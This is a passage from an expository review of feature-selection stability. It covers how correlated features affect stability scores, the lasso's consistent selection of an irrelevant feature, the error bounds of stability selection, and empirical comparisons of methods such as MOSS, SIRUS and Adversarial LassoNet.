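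In the twin example, each twin has a variance of 0.25. The method always selects exactly one of them, so their covariance is −0.25. The sum includes this covariance twice, once for each order of the pair. With c = 1, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the score is 1.

The similarities can also come from expert knowledge. Sechidis and colleagues studied biomarkers in a trial of 1,217 lung cancer patients and treated certain markers as equivalent, such as three measures of liver function. Boosted trees were more stable than a filter called CMIM by the Nogueira score, but CMIM was substantially more stable when the measure accounted for equivalent markers, because it mostly swapped markers within the same biological group.

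The result therefore depends on what counts as similar. Sechidis and colleagues used a correlation threshold of 0.5 in tests on ten public datasets, while Bommert and Rahnenführer use 0.9. One feature explains 25% of the other's variance at a correlation of 0.5, and 81% at 0.9.

Hamer and Dupont's *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* shows that the score of Sechidis and colleagues has no lower limit. Suppose one run selects a single feature from a group of ten perfectly correlated ones, and another run selects all ten. Each run also selects three features from outside the group, one of which is the same in both runs. The two runs share half of their information, but the score is −4. The problem arises when the number of features selected from a group varies, so it does not affect a method that always picks one feature from each correlated group.

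Hamer and Dupont propose a score that matches features between two runs to maximise their shared importance, weighted by their correlation. On one gene dataset, various methods had Nogueira scores of 0.06 to 0.24 and new scores of 0.70 to 0.88. Hamer and Dupont attribute the low Nogueira scores largely to correlated genes. But their score does not correct for chance, and the dataset has only 31 patients. In a sample that small, even unrelated genes have an average absolute correlation of about 0.15, and the matching tends to pair the most correlated genes. Random selections would therefore score well above zero, so part of the increase is not evidence of stability.

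### Comparing what two sets span

Zhang and colleagues avoid a similarity threshold by comparing the predictions that two sets of features make possible. A linear model can produce any weighted sum of its features, and all these sums together form a subspace. The similarity of two sets is

Σ cos²θⱼ

where the θⱼ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. For two single features, this is the squared correlation. For larger sets of uncorrelated features, it is the number of features they share.

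In the breast cancer data, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have a correlation of 0.994. A model that uses the first gene of each pair shares no genes with a model that uses the second. But if genes from different pairs are uncorrelated, the similarity of the two models is 0.974² + 0.994² = 1.94 out of a possible 2.

This approach also detects equivalent sets that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose feature C is the sum of two uncorrelated features, A and B, with equal variance. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} allow the same predictions, so their similarity is 2. But the correlation between B and C is only 0.71, so a pairwise measure with a threshold of 0.9 would not count one as a replacement for the other.

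The same idea gives a stability score for a set of features. For a single feature, the score is the share of its variance that the features selected on each resample can reproduce, averaged over resamples. For a larger set, it is the lowest such average for any weighted sum of the set's features. A set that contains both twins scores close to 0, because a model with only one twin cannot reproduce the small difference between them.

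Zhang and colleagues use this score in an algorithm that adds features one at a time as long as the set's stability stays above a threshold. The algorithm can follow different paths and return several stable sets, which in the twin example would be {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Ordinary stability selection, with a selection-frequency threshold of 0.8, would return only feature 2, because the twins split the selections between them. In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien show that this splitting can leave close substitutes for a strong predictor with lower selection frequencies than many weak features. They propose counting selections for a whole cluster of features, but the analyst has to define the clusters in advance.

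In one simulation with a threshold of 0.8, stability selection chose no features and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection chose eight features and had an error of 9.20, and the subspace method chose 12 and had an error of 0.32. The gap depends heavily on the setting. In another simulation, where Zhang and colleagues tuned each method separately and used the lasso to select features, all three had an error of 0.19 and similar stability scores of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.89.

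### Prediction, causes and advice

Whether a stability score should count swaps between correlated features as instability depends on what the features are for. Bommert and Rahnenführer argue that a method which alternates between nearly identical features is stable, because it always selects the same information. They distinguish this from the instability caused by having too few rows, when a method picks features that help only on one dataset, but both lower a score based on feature names.

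This argument is convincing for prediction. Kim's breast cancer classifiers agreed on most patients even though their gene lists barely overlapped. But replacement is harmless only as long as the features remain correlated. If another hospital measures one of the correlated features with a different instrument, two models that used to agree may disagree. Zhang and colleagues also found pairs of three-gene models that made similar predictions for the outcome they studied, which was the activity of an oestrogen receptor gene, but could differ widely for other outcomes.

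Replacement is a problem when the aim is to find a cause or advise someone on what to change. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total debt and number of credit cards, which are strongly correlated, and only debt affects repayment. Models trained on different samples may use either feature. The lender would advise an applicant to pay off debt if it used one model and to cancel a card if it used the other, but cancelling a card would not make the applicant any more likely to repay. An adjusted score near 1 would hide this conflict, while an unadjusted score of 0.69 would give some sign of it.

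Ein-Dor and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should look for cancer drug targets in the much longer list of genes related to survival, since other groups of 70 genes predict survival as well as the top 70. Known cancer genes such as NRAS, in 260th place, appear far down their ranking.

An unadjusted stability score cannot show which of two correlated features is the cause. If two features are identical, a method that breaks ties by column order selects the same one every time and scores 1, whichever is the cause. A method may also consistently prefer a substitute because it was measured more accurately than the cause. Identifying the cause requires an experiment or knowledge of how the data arose.

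Sometimes an explanation should refer to a group of features rather than a single one. Sechidis and colleagues argue that if a method alternates between two genes involved in kidney function, the kidney has a stable role in the result even if neither gene does. Such a result supports a claim about the kidney but not about either gene.

Reporting both scores lets readers see how much of the instability comes from features replacing one another. In the twin example, the scores are 0.69 and 1, so all of the instability comes from replacement. Readers also need the similarity threshold and a list of the features that replaced each other, because swapping two measures of liver function may matter much less than swapping debt for credit cards.

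### Returning several candidates

When the data do not decide between models, a method can return more than one. The inflated argmax, which Adrian, Soloff and Willett apply to this problem in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, works in three steps:

1. Run the selection method on many subsamples of the data.
2. Give each model a weight equal to the share of subsamples that selected it.
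3. Return every model that could take a clear lead if the weights changed by less than a small distance ε. The required lead is ε/√2.

When two models are well ahead of the others, the method returns both if their weights differ by less than about 0.7ε, and only the leader otherwise.

In one example, the outcome is the sum of features 1 and 3, but feature 2 closely resembles feature 1, and features 4 and 5 closely resemble feature 3. Six two-feature models then fit about equally well. If each has a weight of 1/6, the inflated argmax returns all six, which amounts to "feature 1 or 2, together with feature 3, 4 or 5".

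Stability selection cannot represent this result. Features 1 and 2 each have a selection frequency of 1/2, and the other three each have 1/3. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all five, 0.4 keeps only features 1 and 2, and 0.6 keeps none.

Adrian and colleagues prove that at most a fraction 1/(ε²(n − 1)) of the n rows can, when removed one at a time, leave the old and new selections with no model in common. This assumes an unlimited number of subsamples, each containing half of the rows. To keep the fraction below 5% with 759 rows, ε has to be about 0.16, so the method returns both leading models if their weights differ by less than about 11 percentage points. With 100 times as many rows, that margin shrinks to about one point. More data can therefore reduce the number of models returned, though not when the features are exact copies.

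They also tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells. Each model was a graph showing which proteins are directly related. They removed one cell at a time and compared each new selection with the original one:

| Selection method | Average number of graphs returned | Removals that left no graph in common |
|---|---|---|
| One fit to all the data | 1 | 45.3% |
| Most frequent graph across subsamples | 1 | 11.2% |
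| Connections found in at least half of subsamples | 1 | 1.3% |
| Two most frequent graphs | 2 | 0.8% |
| Inflated argmax | 1.58 | 0.8% |

The inflated argmax was as stable as always returning two graphs, and it returned fewer graphs. Its advantage over keeping the frequent connections was small, at about six removals compared with ten. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because its limit is far above 100% at the ε of 0.02 used here.

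The returned graphs also represent only a small part of the uncertainty. The two most frequent graphs came from 9.3% and 8.5% of the subsamples, so more than 80% of the subsamples produced other graphs. Many of these may differ only slightly, but the method treats any two non-identical graphs as separate models. With thousands of features, few complete models may recur, and the weights would then be of little use for identifying which features can replace each other.

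Several candidate graphs can guide further research. In the protein example, the two leading graphs differ by a single connection between two proteins, and Adrian and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment to examine that relationship.

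## Whether a higher stability score shows a better method

Suppose method A has a higher stability score than method B on the same problem. Concluding that A is the better method takes three premises:

1. A scores higher than B under comparable conditions.
2. A scores higher because its choices depend less on the accidents of the sample and more on the signal, meaning the real relation between the features and the outcome.
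3. Choices of that kind are closer to the truth, or more useful.

### Comparable conditions

Two stability scores can differ because of the number of features selected, the resampling scheme, the measure or the training set size. Sets of 16 features out of 20 can have a higher Dice index than sets of four, even when the larger sets overlap barely more than they would by chance. A method that chooses between two equally good features has a chance-corrected score of 0.70 under ten-fold cross-validation and 0 on disjoint halves. The five sets in the first worked example score 0.52 or 0.80, depending on the measure. In the comparison of significance tests, the 5% test was more stable than the stricter test at 900 rows and less stable at 2,500.

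This premise is the easiest to establish, because an analyst who runs both methods can hold all four conditions fixed. The remaining risk is that A scores higher by chance. The significance test of Nogueira and colleagues accounts for chance in the resampling, but not for the possibility that the dataset happens to favour A.

### High scores from built-in preferences

A method that always returns features 1 to 10 ignores the data, yet it gets the highest possible Nogueira score. Every feature has a selection variance of zero, so the score is exactly 1 for any dataset, resampling scheme and training set size. Correcting for chance doesn't lower the score, because the correction removes only the agreement expected from random selection.

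Bénard and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the average outcome for every case is simple and stable but usually carries no useful information. They therefore count predictive accuracy as a separate requirement for an interpretable model.

Nobody would publish a fixed list as a learning method, but many methods have milder preferences that work in the same way. Return to the choice between two features whose true strengths differ by 0.05, with 100 training rows. Suppose a method adds a bonus of 0.25 to the measured strength of one feature before comparing them. The formula from the section on training set size then gives:

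| Bonus | Picks the stronger feature | Two fresh samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 54% |
| For the weaker feature | 8% | 86% |
| For the stronger feature | 98% | 97% |

Each bonus raises agreement considerably, but only one improves the choice. A preference is therefore not a fault in itself. One that reflects sound knowledge of the subject can make a method both more stable and more accurate. Bénard and colleagues report that restricting the cut points in SIRUS stabilises its rules with almost no loss of accuracy. The lasso's preference for unscaled features with large values has no such justification.

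Shuffling the outcomes separately in each resample can expose these preferences, because it destroys any real relation with the features. In the example, the method with no bonus would make the same selection in two resamples 50% of the time, as expected by chance. The method with a bonus would do so 93% of the time, and the fixed list would still score 1. When the bonus goes to the weaker feature, the method is more consistent on shuffled outcomes than on real ones.

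The analyst has to shuffle separately for each resample. If the analyst shuffles once and then draws overlapping resamples, the resamples share the shuffled dataset's chance associations, and even a method with no built-in bias toward particular features will score above zero.

### Consistent selection of a wrong feature

A method can respond to the data, avoid arbitrary preferences and still settle on an irrelevant feature. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give a small example with three features. Features 1 and 2 are independent, and the outcome depends on both:

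outcome = 2 × feature 1 + 3 × feature 2 + noise

Feature 3 has no effect of its own, but it resembles the other two:

feature 3 = 2/3 × feature 1 + 2/3 × feature 2 + 1/3 × independent noise

All the features and noise terms have a variance of 1. With enough rows, ordinary regression would give feature 3 a weight close to zero, but the lasso does not, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. One unit of weight on feature 3 has roughly the same effect on the prediction as 2/3 of a unit on each of the other two features, or 4/3 in total. Moving weight to feature 3 therefore lowers the penalty, and for small shifts this reduction outweighs the loss of fit.

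Zhao and Yu's general condition uses a total found by predicting the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, multiplying each relevant feature's coefficient by the sign of its true weight, and adding the products. For the lasso to find the right features reliably as data accumulate, this total must essentially lie between −1 and 1. Here it is 4/3, so the condition fails. If the true weights were −2 and 3 instead of 2 and 3, the total would be −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and the lasso could succeed with the same features. An analyst cannot check the condition in advance because it depends on which features matter and in which direction.

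The whole range of outcomes can be worked out for unlimited data. Let the lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights:

| Penalty λ | Selected features |
|---|---|
| Above 3.33 | none |
| 2.33 to 3.33 | 3 |
| 0.67 to 2.33 | 2 and 3 |
| Above 0, up to 0.67 | 1, 2 and 3 |

No value of the penalty λ makes the lasso select only features 1 and 2. When λ is between 2.33 and 3.33, it selects only the irrelevant feature, and with enough rows it does so every time.

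The stability curve gives no warning of this. Suppose seven unrelated features bring the number of candidates to ten, and λ is 0.1. The lasso then selects features 1 and 2 almost every time, and the other figures are approximately:

| n | Selects feature 3 | Selects each unrelated feature | Nogueira score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 32% | 0.34 |
| 400 | 98% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 900 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.99 |

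Part of the rise is deserved, because the seven unrelated features drop out. But feature 3 becomes more firmly established at the same time.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. With λ at 0.1 and plenty of data, the prediction error is only about 3% above the lowest possible. Feature 3 is also the best single predictor, since its correlation with the outcome is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for feature 2 and 0.53 for feature 1. But an experimenter who changed feature 3 would not change the outcome.

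A leaked feature contains information about the outcome that would not be available when the model is used. For example, a hospital table may record a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis the model should predict. A confounded feature is related to the outcome through a common cause. For example, which scanner was used can be related to the outcome because the clinic that owns it receives the most serious cases. Resampling does not remove either problem, because every resample contains the same relation.

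Leaked features can look unusually stable because their association with the outcome tends to be strong. If a leaked feature's association exceeds that of the next strongest feature by 0.6, the two-feature formula gives a 99.9% chance of selecting it with 50 rows. A genuine feature with a margin of 0.05 would need 7,200 rows for the same chance. Removing the leak may therefore lower the stability score while improving the model.

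Stability is also used in clustering, where researchers often choose a number of groups that gives similar groupings on different samples. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) examined this practice for methods that minimise a quantity such as the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. They proved that, with large samples, such a method is stable if the population has a single best grouping and unstable if symmetry makes several groupings equally good.

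Data can have a single best grouping without containing real groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, the best way to divide them into two groups is to cut the line in the middle, so large samples all lead to nearly the same cut. If the points are spread evenly over a square, a vertical cut and a horizontal cut are equally good, and the result can change from sample to sample. The stability score for two groups is therefore lower for the square than for the line, although neither has real groups.

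The theorem concerns clustering, but the feature selection examples follow the same pattern. In Zhao and Yu's design, the lasso's objective has a single minimum that includes an irrelevant feature, so selection becomes stable. When two features are equally good, there are two best answers, so selection stays unstable even though neither is wrong. In large samples, stability mainly reflects whether the method's criterion has one clearly best answer. Whether that answer is correct depends on how well the criterion matches the question.

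### Stability as a necessary condition

These examples show that stability is not sufficient for a good method, but its advocates usually claim only that it is necessary. The statistician Bin Yu treats it as a requirement for meaningful conclusions, and Bénard and colleagues follow Yu, as do Liu and Mazumder (2025) in *MOSS*, a study of stable rule sets. On this view, a low stability score counts against a method, but a high score shows only that the method meets one requirement.

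How often two runs select identical features limits how often a method can be right. Suppose exactly one feature set is correct, and a method returns it with probability p. Two runs on fresh samples both return it with probability p², so they give identical sets at least that often. If only 9% of pairs are identical, the method can be right at most 30% of the time. A high score doesn't show that the method is right, because a method that always returns the same list is perfectly stable even if the list is wrong.

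The calculation assumes a single correct answer. When features are interchangeable, there are several, and a method can score low without making a mistake. A method that always selects feature 2 and one of two identical features can choose a correct set for prediction every time, even though only half of all pairs of its sets match. The method that picked three of five equally useful features scored 0.53 without ever selecting a useless one.

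Yu's requirement still holds if it applies to the analyst's conclusion rather than to the list of selected features. In the twin example, the analyst should not conclude that feature 1 matters and feature 3 does not, because that conclusion is unstable. A stable conclusion is that feature 2 matters, together with feature 1 or 3. Applied this way, the requirement is that a claim be no more specific than the resamples support. That is no reason to prefer a method that breaks ties by column order over one that breaks them at random.

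### A bound on false selections

The case for stability is most precise when it concerns single features. Stability selection, which keeps the features that recur across random halves of the data, comes with a mathematical limit on the number of irrelevant features it keeps. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proved that

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)d)

where E(V) is the expected number of irrelevant features kept, and d is the number of candidates. The threshold π is the selection frequency a feature must reach, and it has to be above 0.5. The analyst may run the method with several penalties on each half-sample, in which case q is the average number of features selected with at least one of them.

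For example, if q is 10, d is 1,000 and π is 0.9, the bound is 100 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.125, or at most one false selection per eight datasets on average. Halving q would divide the bound by four. The analyst can compute the bound without knowing how many features are relevant or how strong they are.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, study a version with complementary pairs, and their proof shows where the formula comes from:

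1. Split the rows at random into two halves, run the method on each half, and repeat this for many pairs of halves.
2. If a feature appears in at least 90% of the halves, both halves must select it in at least 80% of the pairs. In general, a frequency of π requires a share of at least 2π − 1.
3. The two halves have no rows in common. If a feature has a probability p of selection on one half, both halves select it with probability p².
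4. By Markov's inequality, a share that averages p² reaches 2π − 1 with a probability of at most p² / (2π − 1).

In the example, a feature with average selection probability has p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. Its chance of passing the threshold is at most 0.01²/0.8 = 0.000125. Multiplying by 1,000 features gives 0.125 again.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the method is no worse than random guessing and that it treats all irrelevant features alike (exchangeability). The formula does not apply to the fixed list, which fails the second assumption by selecting the same ten features every time and never the others. Applying the formula anyway, with q = 10 and 1,000 candidates, would give 0.125, although all ten features could be irrelevant.

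Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, and their bound holds even with a single pair of halves. In exchange, it limits a different quantity, the number of selected features that have a low selection probability on half-samples. In their example, a method picks 50 of 1,000 features. With a threshold of 0.6, the complementary-pairs version keeps on average at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability as the method selects on one half-sample.

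Feature 3 in Zhao and Yu's design is irrelevant but has a high selection probability, so this bound does not cover it. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues that this limitation matters little, because a feature so strongly correlated with relevant ones that the method often selects it can hardly be called noise. This is reasonable when the aim is prediction or a first screening, but it doesn't help someone looking for a cause.

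Stability selection guarantees a limit on false selections, but this often causes it to miss relevant features. Melikechi and Miller (2024) explain in *Integrated path stability selection* that the usual bounds greatly overestimate the number of false selections, so an analyst who relies on them sets a stricter threshold than necessary. Their version averages selection frequencies over the range of penalties instead of taking the highest, which gives bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a tool that by default keeps features selected in at least 70% of bootstrap samples, comes with a warning that the features it leaves out may still be informative.

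Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, each with activity measurements for 4,088 genes. They left six genes related to vitamin production unchanged and shuffled the other 4,082 across samples, which made them irrelevant. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The four genes that stability selection chose most often were all among the six unshuffled ones.

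A further modification, the randomised lasso, randomly strengthens each feature's penalty on every run. It ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right features in cases where the ordinary lasso fails.

Zhao and Yu's example shows how this is possible. Suppose each feature's penalty is randomly set to either a small base value or five times that value, and data are plentiful. Features 1 and 2, which are relevant, are then selected on every run. The lasso drops feature 3, which is irrelevant, when its penalty exceeds 2/3 of the other two penalties combined. This happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations, so feature 3 has a selection frequency of 62.5% and a threshold of 90% removes it. Varying the method in this way separates the relevant features from the irrelevant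 one, whereas resampling the rows alone would have left feature 3's selection frequency close to 100%.

The vitamin test was easier than Zhao and Yu's design in one respect, because no shuffled gene could act as feature 3 does. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied the same shuffle to all 4,082 genes, which preserved the correlations among them but broke their correlations with the six unshuffled genes.

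### Tuning for stability

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether pursuing stability helps to find the relevant features. They simulated 2,000 cases in two classes, with 100 features. The first 50 differed between the classes and were equally informative, while the other 50 were noise. They varied the correlation among the relevant features from 0 to 0.8.

They used half of the cases to choose two penalties for the lasso, with 100 bootstrap samples for each candidate value. The first penalty maximised the likelihood, a measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit cases outside the bootstrap sample. The second had a slightly lower likelihood but a higher Nogueira score. They then fitted the lasso to the other half of the cases with each penalty and counted the false positives (noise features selected) and false negatives (relevant features left out).

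| Correlation | False positives, likelihood only | False positives, both criteria | False negatives, likelihood only | False negatives, both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 39 |

In the two cases where the lasso had selected noise features, adding stability as a criterion removed all of them, but also one relevant feature. This is the clearest evidence here for the third premise, because the features selected under the more stable setting were also much closer to the truly relevant set.

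The models also became smaller, from 45 features to 30 in one case and from 24 to 11 in the other. The stability criterion worked by favouring a stronger penalty. Other rules that favour strong penalties, such as choosing the smallest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest, might have removed the same noise features. Nogueira and colleagues did not test such a rule in this comparison.

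They also tuned an elastic net, which combines the penalties of the lasso and ridge regression and tends to keep correlated features together. At a correlation of 0.8, the setting with the highest likelihood had a stability score of 0.34 and misclassified 14% of cases. Another setting had the same error rate but a stability score of 0.98. With that setting, the elastic net selected all 50 relevant features on every bootstrap sample and rarely selected noise features.

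The design helps explain the equal error rates. A single relevant feature is enough to classify about 84% of cases correctly, and the best possible classifier reaches only about 87%. Very different feature sets can therefore have nearly the same accuracy, and when they do, an analyst gives up little accuracy by using stability as a second criterion.

The design also suits the elastic net, because the correlated features are all relevant. If only one of the 50 had been relevant and the rest only correlated with it, a method that keeps correlated features together could have selected 49 wrong features just as consistently. As in the vitamin test, the noise features were uncorrelated with the relevant ones. The experiment shows that stability can help identify features selected by chance, but it does not test for features that are consistently misleading.

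### Accuracy and stability at the same model size

More recent studies control the size of the models. Liu and Mazumder compared methods that build short lists of rules on 30 regression datasets, using 15 rules per list. They measured stability by the average Dice index across the ten folds of a cross-validation. Their own method, MOSS, starts with about 1,000 candidate rules from a random forest and records how often each rule appears. It then looks for the set of 15 rules that has the lowest prediction error while keeping their combined frequency above a chosen minimum. Raising the minimum puts more emphasis on stability.

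The seven methods had the following average ranks, where 1 is best. Liu and Mazumder report each method's accuracy rank and the average of its accuracy and stability ranks, so the stability rank here is twice that average minus the accuracy rank.

| Method | Accuracy rank | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| MOSS, high minimum | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| MOSS, medium minimum | 3.4 | 3.9 |
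| RuleFit | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| MOSS, low minimum | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| FIRE | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| GLRM | 3.0 | 6.0 |

SIRUS, which chooses rules by frequency alone, was the most stable method and nearly the least accurate. FIRE and GLRM, which choose rules for accuracy and brevity, had low stability and high accuracy. RuleFit did poorly on both, so a less stable method is not necessarily more accurate.

Accepting slightly lower stability improved accuracy considerably. On 24 datasets where SIRUS and the high-minimum version of MOSS were within one standard error of each other in stability, MOSS explained on average 10% more of the variance, in relative terms. Compared with FIRE, MOSS explained 2% less of the variance, but its Dice index was almost three times as high.

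In one of their case studies, on the position of seabirds in the food chain, with 18,000 samples, ten rules from SIRUS explained 30% of the variance, about half as much as a random forest. Rules from FIRE explained 59%, but none of them recurred in every repeat of the analysis. Rules from MOSS explained 57%, and five recurred every time. A researcher who ranked the methods by stability alone would have had no reason to look beyond SIRUS, which explained the least variance.

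The results differ from those of Bénard and colleagues, who found SIRUS close to the most accurate methods and RuleFit the most accurate of all. Their datasets were classification problems, and they let the number of rules differ between methods. Fixing the number makes the stability scores comparable, but it can give a method too many or too few rules. Liu and Mazumder also wrote their own version of SIRUS. Their training sets shared eight ninths of their rows, so all the methods would probably be less stable on fresh samples.

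*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example of how much the feature budget matters. LassoNet is a neural network with a lasso-like penalty that can remove input features entirely. Huang and colleagues trained it to also predict well on inputs shifted slightly in the most harmful direction. They call this stability, by which they mean robustness to altered inputs rather than agreement across training sets.

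They applied both versions to a lung cancer screening dataset with 1,264 measurements of light scattered by each sample:

| Feature budget | Standard model | Stability-driven model |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| About 250 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

The stability-driven model was 19 percentage points less accurate with the small budget and 14 points more accurate with the large one. Huang and colleagues suggest that with few features, favoring stability removes measurements that are sensitive to disturbance but useful for prediction.

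However, the dataset has only 87 samples, and the test set was about a fifth of them, so a difference of 19 points corresponds to roughly three people. Huang and colleagues also give no feature-set stability score for these data, so the result cannot show that selecting more consistent features raised or lowered the accuracy.

They did measure such agreement on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but not in the final test. With nearly the same number of features as the standard model, the stability-driven model had a higher average Jaccard index across random seeds (0.52 against 0.46) and higher accuracy in the final test (51.7% against 47.3%). Both models were about 85% accurate when the colours still matched, so both still relied heavily on colour. This reliance showed up only on test data where colour no longer predicted the label.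 Resampling the training images would not have revealed it, because colour is a good predictor in every resample.

### What a fair comparison reports

Someone who wants to claim that A is better than B because it is more stable can support the claim with a few additional results:

- *Equal model sizes.* Both methods should select the same number of features from the same candidates, at several sizes.
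- *Two baselines.* A random selector shows how much agreement to expect by chance. A fixed list scores 1 and shows how well a method can predict without choosing features from the data. If A is hardly more accurate than the fixed list, its stability says little about learning. Scores on separately shuffled outcomes show how much of the stability comes from built-in preferences.
- *Several training set sizes.* Because the stability curves of two methods can cross, the comparison should cover several values of n, with disjoint or freshly simulated samples at each.
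- *Accuracy on new data.* The same table should give the accuracy of each model at each size, since neither accuracy nor stability can stand in for the other.
- *Intervals.* The interval for the difference between A and B should take account of shared resamples. Repeating the comparison on separate datasets or blocks of rows shows whether A's lead is larger than the variation between datasets.
- *A simulation with known truth.* This is the only item on the list that directly counts how many selected features are wrong.

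Checks on individual features can supplement these comparisons. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences. The system tests whether each candidate feature recurs across random subsamples, whether it is associated with the outcome by itself, and whether the model loses accuracy without it.

Feature 3 in Zhao and Yu's design would pass the first two checks. It would fail the third if features 1 and 2 were also in the model, because refitting without feature 3 would not reduce the explained variance. If the model contained only features 2 and 3, removing feature 3 would reduce the explained variance from 87% to 64%, and the feature would look essential. Interchangeable features cause the opposite error. Removing either one does not reduce the explained variance, so each looks unnecessary even if both carry important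 information. A leaked feature would pass all three checks.

Shuffled genes and independent noise features are the easiest irrelevant features to reject in a simulation, because they resemble the relevant features only by chance. A harder and more realistic test keeps the real feature values and generates only the outcome, from a small set of features that the analyst chooses. The irrelevant features then keep their natural correlations with the relevant ones. The analyst can then count false positives separately for features that are strongly and weakly correlated with the chosen set, to see whether the more stable method avoids both kinds of false positive or only the weakly correlated ones, which are easier to avoid.
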